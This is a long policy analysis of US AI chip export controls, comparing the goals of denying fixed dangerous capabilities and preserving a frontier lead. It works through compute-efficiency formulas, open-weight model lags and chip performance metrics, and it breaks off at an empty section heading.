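# Designing AI chip export controls to deny fixed capabilities and preserve a frontier lead

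## The two goals and why they pull a chip control regime apart

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips are government rules that determine which foreign buyers may receive the processors used to train and run AI models. The United States has applied them to China since 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. BIS has rewritten the chip rules several times since the first set.

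Governments use AI chip export controls to keep certain actors from ever reaching a given dangerous capability and to keep their own country ahead of a rival. These goals can require different decisions about how powerful the withheld chips should be, how long to withhold them, and from whom. A single rule can still seem to serve both, because both start with withholding powerful chips.

### Why governments can control AI chips

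Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of compute (the total number of calculations), which developers get from tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Unlike software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing, each chip has to be made in a factory, and customs officers can count it.

Only a few companies design and make such chips. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) a distant second. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the leading designs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce almost all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked next to each chip and feeds it data. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the trade in nuclear equipment.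 Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

The comparison favours control, with two reservations. First, Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing more compute, and concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if better algorithms or training spread over many sites broke that link. Second, the concentration could fade. The Chinese company Huawei already designs its own Ascend AI chips and has them made in China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Chinese memory maker CXMT leads the country's effort to produce HBM.

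### How a US export control works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS administers the act through regulations and the Commerce Control List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on why BIS controls the item and where the item is going.

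Nvidia's H200 was the company's second-best AI chip when President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China. An exporter first finds the chip on the control list under entry 3A090, which sorts AI chips by technical measures such as total processing performance (TPP), a rating of speed. The exporter then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries. A company with its headquarters or a parent company in a D:5 country can face the same restrictions when it buys through an office elsewhere. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and people that need a licence for many goods, regardless of how it treats others in the same country.

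If the sale needs a licence, the outcome depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows exceptional reasons; some lawyers quoted by the Congressional Research Service describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts. The policy also affects whether companies apply at all. They seldom do under a presumption of denial, so when BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

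These controls would matter little if they applied only to goods exported from the United States, since most of Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS widened the rule in 2020 to cover any firm that used such technology to make chips for Huawei. A later version for advanced computing chips applies to every destination, and BIS kept that scope when it revised the regime in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

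One gap stayed open much longer because, from 2009, BIS took the position that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not bar a data centre abroad from serving customers to whom nobody could legally have shipped the chips. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap.

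### The denial goal and the lead goal

The denial goal is to keep an actor below a fixed level of AI capability, however capable the best systems are. According to Belfield, fears of cyber-weapons and biological weapons led governments to start regulating the most capable models. An extremist group, or a small state with a secret weapons programme, might want a model that could guide it through making a pathogen. If it got one, the existence of a far better model elsewhere would do little to reduce the danger, unless the better model also supplied a defence.

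The goal of preserving a lead is to keep a rival some distance behind the best systems, measured as a ratio of computing power or as time. The clearest example of such a rival is China, whose companies build models that compete with the leading American ones. This goal does not require denying the rival any particular level of capability. A Chinese model far better than anything available three years ago does not reduce the lead if American developers have advanced at least as much.

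A chip control regime can meet one goal and miss the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that the leading American developer owns chips equivalent to 1,000,000 H200s, its rival owns the equivalent of 100,000, and a dangerous model takes 200,000 to train. If both stocks triple over a year, the lead is still ten to one, so a regime designed to preserve it has succeeded, but the rival now has 300,000, enough to train the dangerous model. Suppose instead that controls hold the rival to 150,000 over the year while construction in the United States stalls. The rival still has too few chips to train the model, but the lead has fallen to less than seven to one.

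While only the most capable models have a dangerous capability, withholding the best chips serves both goals. The goals diverge as the frontier, meaning the most capable models and chips of the day, advances and older chips become good enough to produce that capability. Each design choice then depends on which goal the controls are meant to serve.

| Design choice | Denial goal | Lead goal |
|---|---|---|
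| Performance level above which a chip needs a licence | Low, set by what the dangerous capability takes | High, a little below the best chips on sale |
| Change over time | Lasting; if it moves, it moves down as developers learn to do more with less | Rises with each generation of chips |
| Countries covered | Nearly all, since a small group can buy or rent anywhere | The rival, and places through which it buys |
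| Quantity | A small absolute limit per buyer, since many weak chips add up | A limit relative to the leader's own stock |
| Rival chip industries | Hardly tolerable, since any uncontrolled seller can supply the actor | Tolerable while they stay behind |

The second row explains much of the dispute over existing rules. The October 2022 controls counted logic chips made on a 14- or 16-nanometre process as advanced, although leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, treats this as a plain error because BIS set a static threshold that industry had already passed. Triolo advises companies on China and is a critic of the controls, and his point is fair for a regime meant to preserve a frontier lead. It does not apply to the denial goal, under which the threshold is supposed to stay fixed as the industry moves past it.

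The two goals also differ in how much leakage is acceptable. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that controls need not be leak-proof. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) describes smuggled chips as arriving in small, irregular batches at high prices, which makes them of little use to a company that needs thousands of matching chips for weeks on end. That is a good argument about a rival at the frontier. But the same small batch might be enough for an extremist group, depending on how much compute the weapon-related model takes. If it is enough, a regime that tolerates modest smuggling has failed at denial, even if it does everything FDD claims for it.

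Proposed regimes also mix features suited to the two goals. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with certified regulation of frontier AI could import advanced chips. Its coverage is as wide as the denial goal requires, but it applies to state-of-the-art chips. As better chips came out, older ones would eventually fall outside the agreement and could be traded without its restrictions.

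The controls may themselves help rival chip industries grow. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that the controls clearly accelerated Beijing's drive for self-reliance. FDD counters that China has put state money into chips since 2014, years before the controls took shape. Both can be right, because the controls could have sped up a programme that was already under way. A rival industry that grows under the controls is a drawback for the lead goal, but it could make the controls ineffective for the denial goal if it came to sell chips to any buyer.

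### What US officials have said they want

Official statements have moved between the two goals and often combined them. The fullest statement of the lead goal came from President Biden's national security adviser, three weeks before the first chip controls. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology summit on 16 September that the United States had long sought only "relative" advantages in key technologies, on a "sliding scale" where staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. He argued that this no longer suited the times, and that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the technologies on which many others depend, including the most advanced processors and memory.

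This change matters to a designer because a sliding scale lets officials calculate a threshold by taking the best chip on sale and permitting the one two generations behind it. "As large as possible" gives them no way to calculate a threshold and no reason to raise one once they have set it. A regime that follows it to the letter will therefore look much like one built for denial, with a fixed threshold as the frontier advances, although it targets a competitor and leaves most of the world alone. Sullivan also cited the sanctions on Russia as evidence that controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, degrade its forces on the battlefield.

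The US government came closest to stating the denial goal in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that sorted countries into three tiers. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying destinations willing to accept safety and security conditions. The Congressional Research Service instead says that BIS meant the rule to curtail China's access to chips and computing power through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

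The aims that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for its 2026 rules are more modest than Sullivan's. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened a path for the H200, cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and attaches conditions to sales so that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Read literally, that requires only a lead greater than zero. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, said in the agency's announcement that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had discarded, and Triolo also sees the debate over Nvidia's sales to China moving back towards one.

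In November 2026 the emphasis shifted again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, that it says is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It also commits the United States to promoting the global adoption of its technology. It doesn't specify any capability to deny or the size of any lead to preserve.

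Outside observers have struggled to find a single aim in this record. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a February memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) found that the H200 decision still left unsettled whether the policy was meant to cap China's capability, slow its advance, or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. They also asked what end state the government wants and how it would measure success. A cap is the denial goal applied to a state, and slowing is the lead goal, provided that the United States does not slow as well. Shaping is a third aim, which is to keep Chinese companies on American chips in the hope that Washington retains some influence over them.

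The H200 decision looks different by each standard. As a cap, it loosens controls, since Tang and Tran put the H200 at about six times the power of the H20, until then the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could legally buy. As a way of slowing China, it might still be defensible if American companies installed enough of Nvidia's newer chips over the same period to keep their lead. As shaping, it seems to be failing, because the memo finds no sign that the sales are altering China's push to build its own industry. Without an agreed aim, officials can defend almost any threshold by a standard their critics do not accept, and critics can attack it by a standard officials do not accept.

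The regime's designers still have to set one threshold, one list of countries and one quantity limit at a time. Can one set of rules serve both goals, and how much would it reduce sales, strain alliances and speed up the growth of the rival's own chip industry?

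## Stating each goal as something that can be measured

To tell whether chip controls are working, their designer needs a different measure for each goal. The measure of denial is the date when a given actor could obtain a model with a given capability. A lead can be measured as a ratio of computing power or as the time by which the rival trails. A short formula gives a rough estimate for each goal. With current figures, both estimates depend heavily on how fast software improves, which chip rules can influence only indirectly.

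### How long denial lasts

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes an amount of compute C₀ today. The amount falls as developers find better algorithms and better training data. If their methods become *a* times more efficient every year, then after *t* years the same capability takes

C(t) = C₀ / aᵗ

Denial ends when the actor's own compute reaches C(t). Even on a fixed budget that compute grows, because chips get cheaper. For an actor that can afford an amount K today and *h* times as much each year, the two quantities meet after

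t = ln(C₀ / K) / ln(a × h) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. As an illustration, take a group that can afford a thousandth of the compute it needs. Software efficiency triples each year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much chip performance, so the group gains 4.2-fold a year from the two together. It can train the model in about 4.8 years. A group starting with a ten-thousandth would need 6.4 years, so a tenfold cut in computing power buys only another 1.6 years.

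The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of the real rates. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to its *Trends in AI* (2026). Growth in software efficiency is much harder to estimate, because researchers have to infer it from models already released, whose developers often keep the training compute secret, and because most benchmarks (standard tests of ability) become too easy within a few years to show a long trend. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The studies he drew on have central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold, with error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

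Ho's figure is higher than many earlier ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them: an Epoch AI estimate that the requirement halves every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and about 3-fold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). Part of the difference is that Ho tries to include post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason through problems. His figure is also less certain, because public data on how much compute that stage takes are scarce.

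The table applies the formula to the group that has a thousandth of the compute it needs. In the middle column, the group keeps buying chips whose performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year. In the last column, a perfect control holds the group's compute at today's level.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Time to reach the capability, buying better chips | Time to reach it, compute frozen |
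|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.3 years | 10.0 years |
| 3-fold | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 50-fold | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

The difference between the two columns is the time a freeze gains. A freeze gains more than three and a half years if software improves slowly, and about five months at Ho's best guess for the rate of improvement. The plausible range for software progress is wide enough to make the same rule look either valuable or nearly pointless, so a designer who has to justify a denial regime needs a view on that progress before choosing any chip threshold.

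Lasting denial also requires a limit that keeps falling. The hypothetical dangerous model needs 200,000 H200 chips to train. After five years, it would need two if efficiency improved tenfold each year, or about 820 if it improved threefold each year. A government could plausibly track purchases of 820 data-centre chips but would struggle to track purchases of two.

Those figures assume that the rate is constant and the same for everyone, and there are reasons to doubt both. Ho describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times that size. If efficiency gains generally grow with scale, a small group benefits less from each advance than a leading developer does, and denial lasts longer than the table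 suggests.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, has the opposite effect. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A group that can query a better model may be able to do the same, so denial depends on how efficiently a group can catch up with a capability somebody else already has. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a rate far above the usual estimates. A critic in the post's discussion thought that figure too high, but threefold too low. At 60-fold a year, even the group with frozen compute would need only 1.7 years.

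### What a lead is worth in time

Gains in compute efficiency end the denial of a fixed capability, but they don't necessarily shrink a frontier lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such gains. The access effect lets more actors afford a model of a given performance, and the performance effect lets every actor get a better model for the same investment. In the paper's example, the developer with the most compute reaches a capability first. Further gains bring that capability within reach of a developer with a moderate budget, but by then the largest developer can build a considerably better model.

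A tenfold efficiency gain lets a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute do everything the leader could do before, but the leader still has ten times as much compute. The largest developers also reach dangerous capabilities first, which helps with denial because governments can see a capability in those developers' models before smaller actors have it, provided that somebody tests for it.

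The lead formula turns the ratio into time. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the rival's. Let *g* be the yearly growth of the leader's effective compute, which is its physical compute multiplied by its gain in software efficiency. If both sides use equally good software, the rival today is where the leader was when the leader had R times less effective compute, so

lag = ln R / ln g years

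If the leader triples its physical compute each year and software efficiency also triples, effective compute grows ninefold a year. A tenfold lead is then worth about one year.

At current rates, a tenfold lead is worth less, about seven months. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which, multiplied by Ho's tenfold software gain, makes effective compute grow fiftyfold a year. Over Ho's whole range for software, the lead is worth between five months and a year. With the tenfold software gain, it would be worth nearly nine months if training compute grew only as fast as the combined computing power of new AI chips sold, which is rising 2.5-fold a year.

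A lead can therefore hold steady as a ratio of chips while shrinking in time. If progress speeds up from ninefold to fiftyfold a year and the ratio stays at ten to one, the lead in time falls by over 40%. Keeping the rival a full year behind at that faster rate takes a ratio of fifty to one, and keeping it two years behind takes 2,500 to one. The ratio is easier to regulate because officials can count chips, but the lead in time is closer to what a government wants to know, since it determines how long the country has exclusive use of a capability.

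Slowing the rival widens the lead gradually. Suppose controls held a rival's physical compute flat while the leader's grew fivefold a year and both kept improving their software. The ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's would rise fivefold a year, and the rival would fall about five months further behind for each year the freeze lasted.

The formula measures how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the backward-looking gap and the time the rival will need to reach today's frontier the forward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is harder to estimate because it depends on the rival's growth, but it is the one that controls directly affect. A rival whose compute is fixed at a tenth of the leader's, and who gains tenfold a year from software alone, would need a year to match today's best model,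 even though the leader passed the rival's present level only seven months ago.

Two comparisons give a partial measure of the compute ratio between American and Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor". In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI estimates, in a November 2026 report listed in its *Our latest work*, that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. That ratio of about fourteen to one is worth roughly eight months at fiftyfold annual growth. Neither comparison covers everything that a country's developers own or rent, and a spending ratio equals a compute ratio only if both sides pay the same prices. A government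 serious about the lead goal would have to measure all the compute on each side.

### How far other models trail in late 2026

Test scores can be used to check the formula. Most published comparisons are between open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numerical parameters needed to run the model), and proprietary models, whose developers keep them private. This division overlaps with the one between China and the United States, since several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish weights too.

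Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days by taking an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finding the first date on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* also compares cyber capabilities separately.

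| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot), 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo), 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model in cyber capabilities (GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai), October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
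| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |

The seven-month average for Chinese models matches the formula's result for a tenfold lead. The match is encouraging but partly luck, because the software rate could be anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold.

Some of the spread in the table comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, only because time had passed without a change to the model. The gap also widens and narrows over longer periods. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* combines four benchmarks into one score, on which Meta's open Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A licensing rule tied to the lag on a single day would change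 with the release schedules of a few companies, so an average over a year or more is a better guide.

The measured size of a lead also depends on the unit. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models lag by four months, or 8 index points. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months.

Results also vary by subject, and for either goal the dangerous subjects matter more than the average. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The release is compatible with Amodei's estimate because general benchmarks are a poor measure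 of hacking ability. Epoch AI's October finding of a six-to-seven-month gap in cyber falls at the short end of his range.

All of these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This omission is serious for the lead goal, because a government can benefit from the best model its companies have built whether or not they sell it. It matters less for denial, because an unreleased model adds nothing to what an extremist group can do unless somebody steals it.

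### Released weights as a limit on denial

The denial formula assumes that the actor has to train the model itself. Once any developer publishes the weights of a model with the capability, the actor only has to run it, which takes a small fraction of the compute that training does. Denial therefore ends when the actor could train such a model or when somebody publishes one, whichever comes first.

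On the best current estimates, the group with a thousandth of the compute it needs would take about 2.6 years to train the model. If open-weight developers keep trailing the frontier by four to seven months, it could download an equivalent in well under a year. Tighter chip limits on the group would not delay the download. Chip limits could help only by slowing the developer who publishes the weights, or by leaving the group with too few chips to run the model.

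Export controls can slow a Chinese publisher of model weights but not an American one, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, the best proprietary model had passed Ergo's level less than six months earlier. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing tomorrow, an extremist group would have to wait about three months longer to download a given level of general capability, which is the gap between Kimi and Ergo. A denial regime that licenses chips but doesn't restrict American weights therefore still lets such a group download capable models. Its own government could restrict those weights too, but that would hurt the researchers and companies that use open models.

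Using chip controls to keep the group from running the model would require licensing the graphics cards in gaming computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* explains that this finding is based on several general benchmarks, and a small model that does well on those may still be weak at a specialised and dangerous task.

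The cost of using a model is also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

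This is the cost of using a model, so it can't stand in for *a* in the denial formula, which concerns training. It reflects competition between sellers as well as better technology. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they suggest that sellers briefly charge a premium until rivals catch up. And where the cheapest model is proprietary, the seller can refuse a suspicious customer. The trend does show that an actor with a capable model needs less money each year to use it at scale.

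Cyberattacks provide the clearest example so far. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on tests in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases of the browser, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which made the model, is one of the two developers that together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic. A developer with far less compute than the leaders thus made this capability available to anyone who can download the model and rent chips to run it.

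### Buying time to adapt

If denial only ever works for a time, a government has to decide how to use that time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should use it to build defences. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The worry is that AI models will become good enough at coding and science to help people attack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, and that enough people would try. Toner rejects the view that governments must therefore keep such models out of their hands, because she thinks this can't work for long. A capability is expensive when it first appears and then becomes steadily cheaper, so a government trying to keep it from everyone would have to police ever smaller developers and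 ever more ordinary computers. She considers that unrealistic and authoritarian.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more companies can build them, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. This definition helps someone designing export controls because it separates how far a capability has spread from how much damage it does once it has spread, both of which a government can change.

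The best reply to Toner is that a buffer helps only if it lasts at least as long as the defence takes to build. Companies can patch software in days or weeks, but building vaccine factories or fitting public buildings with better air filters takes years. If the buffer for a model that helps design pathogens is seven months and the defence takes five years, people are exposed for more than four years, and every further month of denial shortens that period. Anderljung and Hazell conclude in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting access to some AI capabilities will probably become more necessary as systems become more capable, though they regard restriction as one of several ways to reduce misuse.

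This reply doesn't refute Toner's main point. The arithmetic supports her on permanence, since even a perfect freeze on a group's chips delays it by a finite number of years, and released weights usually make the delay much shorter. But her argument is a weak objection to a regime that aims for a stated delay. The remaining disagreement is over how long each defence takes, and whether some attacks are so much easier than the defence against them that no amount of preparation would suffice. Only permanent denial would work against any such attacks, and chip controls can't provide that alone.

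A designer can apply this by stating the denial goal as a number of years for each danger. If officials believe that protection against engineered pathogens will take five years to develop, they can use the formula to calculate the most compute an actor can be allowed today. If that limit is too low to enforce, the controls need to be combined with other measures, such as limits on publishing the weights of the models concerned.

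Evidence from Britain in late 2026 gives both sides some support. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who resell access to a company's models without permission). The agency also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

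These attacks exploited known weaknesses with known remedies, so organisations could have adapted, as Toner would expect. But time to adapt is worth little if organisations don't use it, and many hadn't done the basic work even though the models had been visibly improving. The report is weaker evidence on whether denial has failed, because the agency found that the tools made existing attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no new capability.

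### What chip controls can and cannot have caused

Nobody has measured what the lag would have been without controls, so supporters can't show that the controls succeeded by citing the seven-month average lag, and critics can't show that they failed by citing Kimi's 93 days. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models begins in 2023, after the first controls took effect in October 2022, so it has no data from before the controls.

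Chip access is also only one of the factors that determine a lag. Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells and designs its own, yet its best open-weight model trails Moonshot's by about three months. Export controls can't explain that gap, but Amazon's spending on the model or the skill of its researchers might. Spending and skill affect Chinese companies' lag too, and distillation can shorten it without extra chips. A shortage of money can lengthen it, and the more than tenfold gap in spending between Anthropic and two Chinese developers partly reflects how much capital each could raise.

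Some of the trends in this record have little or nothing to do with the controls. Better chip performance per dollar accounts for about 1.5-fold of the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of use, and most of the rest comes from better software and competition. The illegal resale of access that the NCSC describes involves no export of a chip to the attacker. Chip controls also explain little of any delay in the spread of dangerous capabilities to small groups, because those groups have so far depended on what other people publish.

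It is reasonable to think that the controls have raised the ratio of American to Chinese compute, since the Horinger data centre runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips and US law has kept Nvidia's best products out of China, although China's limited chip output also matters. The lead formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, each doubling of the ratio adds about two months to the lag. If American developers would have had a fivefold advantage anyway and the controls made it tenfold, the controls account for about two of the seven months. If Chinese companies would otherwise have had as much compute as American ones, the controls account for all seven.

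## Choosing what to measure on a chip

The formulas for denial and for a lead both depend on a developer's total compute. An exporter usually knows only what it is shipping, so export controls need a test that anyone can apply to a single chip from its data sheet. The United States has relied mainly on arithmetic speed, and at different times has added chip-to-chip bandwidth, speed per unit of silicon and memory bandwidth. Nvidia redesigned its products for China after each of the first two sets of rules, and the redesigns are the best evidence of what each measure misses.

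### Arithmetic speed

AI models do most of their work by multiplying large tables of numbers. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines total processing performance as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry conventionally counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the data sheet, often in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies.

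Nvidia's H200 runs at 989.5 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. AMD's MI325X runs at about 1,300 teraflops and has a TPP of about 20,800, just under the 21,000 threshold that BIS set in January 2026.

The formula includes bit length because a chip's speed depends on how many bits each number uses. Developers can store a model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which loses precision but usually doubles the speed with each halving. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832, so using fewer bits doesn't by itself raise TPP.

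For at least one chip, TPP depends on whether it is calculated with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released up to 2025. The newest, the B300, runs at 4,500 teraflops with 8-bit numbers but 14,000 with 4-bit numbers, because Nvidia made its 4-bit arithmetic unusually fast. Its TPP is 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits. The rule uses the highest value, so the B300 scores 56,000.

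BIS also excludes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips zeros. This can double the advertised speed, but only for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros in a set pattern.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | TPP | Chips needed to match one H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | about 1,300 | about 20,800 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 1 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming card, 2022) | 330 | 5,285 | 3.0 |
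| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 6.7 |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 125 | 2,000 | 7.9 |

These are all peak figures. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates them at a clock speed the chip can hold only for a limited time before it overheats. Regulators can still use them, because the exaggeration is similar from chip to chip and anybody can check the data sheet. A bigger problem is that they measure only arithmetic, which is just part of what a chip does.

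### Memory and the links between chips

A chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. Running a language model is particularly demanding on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads from its memory, because the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the weights used to generate it.

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so fetching the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per weight, takes less than half a millisecond. The older H100, which has the same TPP as the H200, reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second and takes 21 milliseconds to fetch the weights. The H20 is therefore faster for a single user, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

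The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the model at once, because the chip can read the weights once and apply them to every user's next token, so arithmetic takes up more of the time. On these figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users, ignoring the extra data the chip keeps for each conversation.

Memory capacity determines the minimum number of chips a model needs. The weights of a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes. Storing them takes thirteen H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, or eight H200s, which hold 141 gigabytes each.

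Chip-to-chip bandwidth matters most in training. A developer spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. For the 70-billion-weight model, one set of gradients in 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes, whereas a token of finished text takes up a few bytes. Slow links therefore leave chips idle during training until the data arrives, but a small cluster can still run a model to answer questions.

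Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a treaty could use this difference. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another, but their link to the outside has enough bandwidth only for text, not for gradients. Inspectors would have to visit the data centre to check the links, and the limit might also prevent a model from producing images or video. The idea is harder to use as a test for exports, because a seller can fix the speed of a chip's own connections but can't control how the buyer arranges the data centre.

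### The October 2022 rule and the chips that fitted under it

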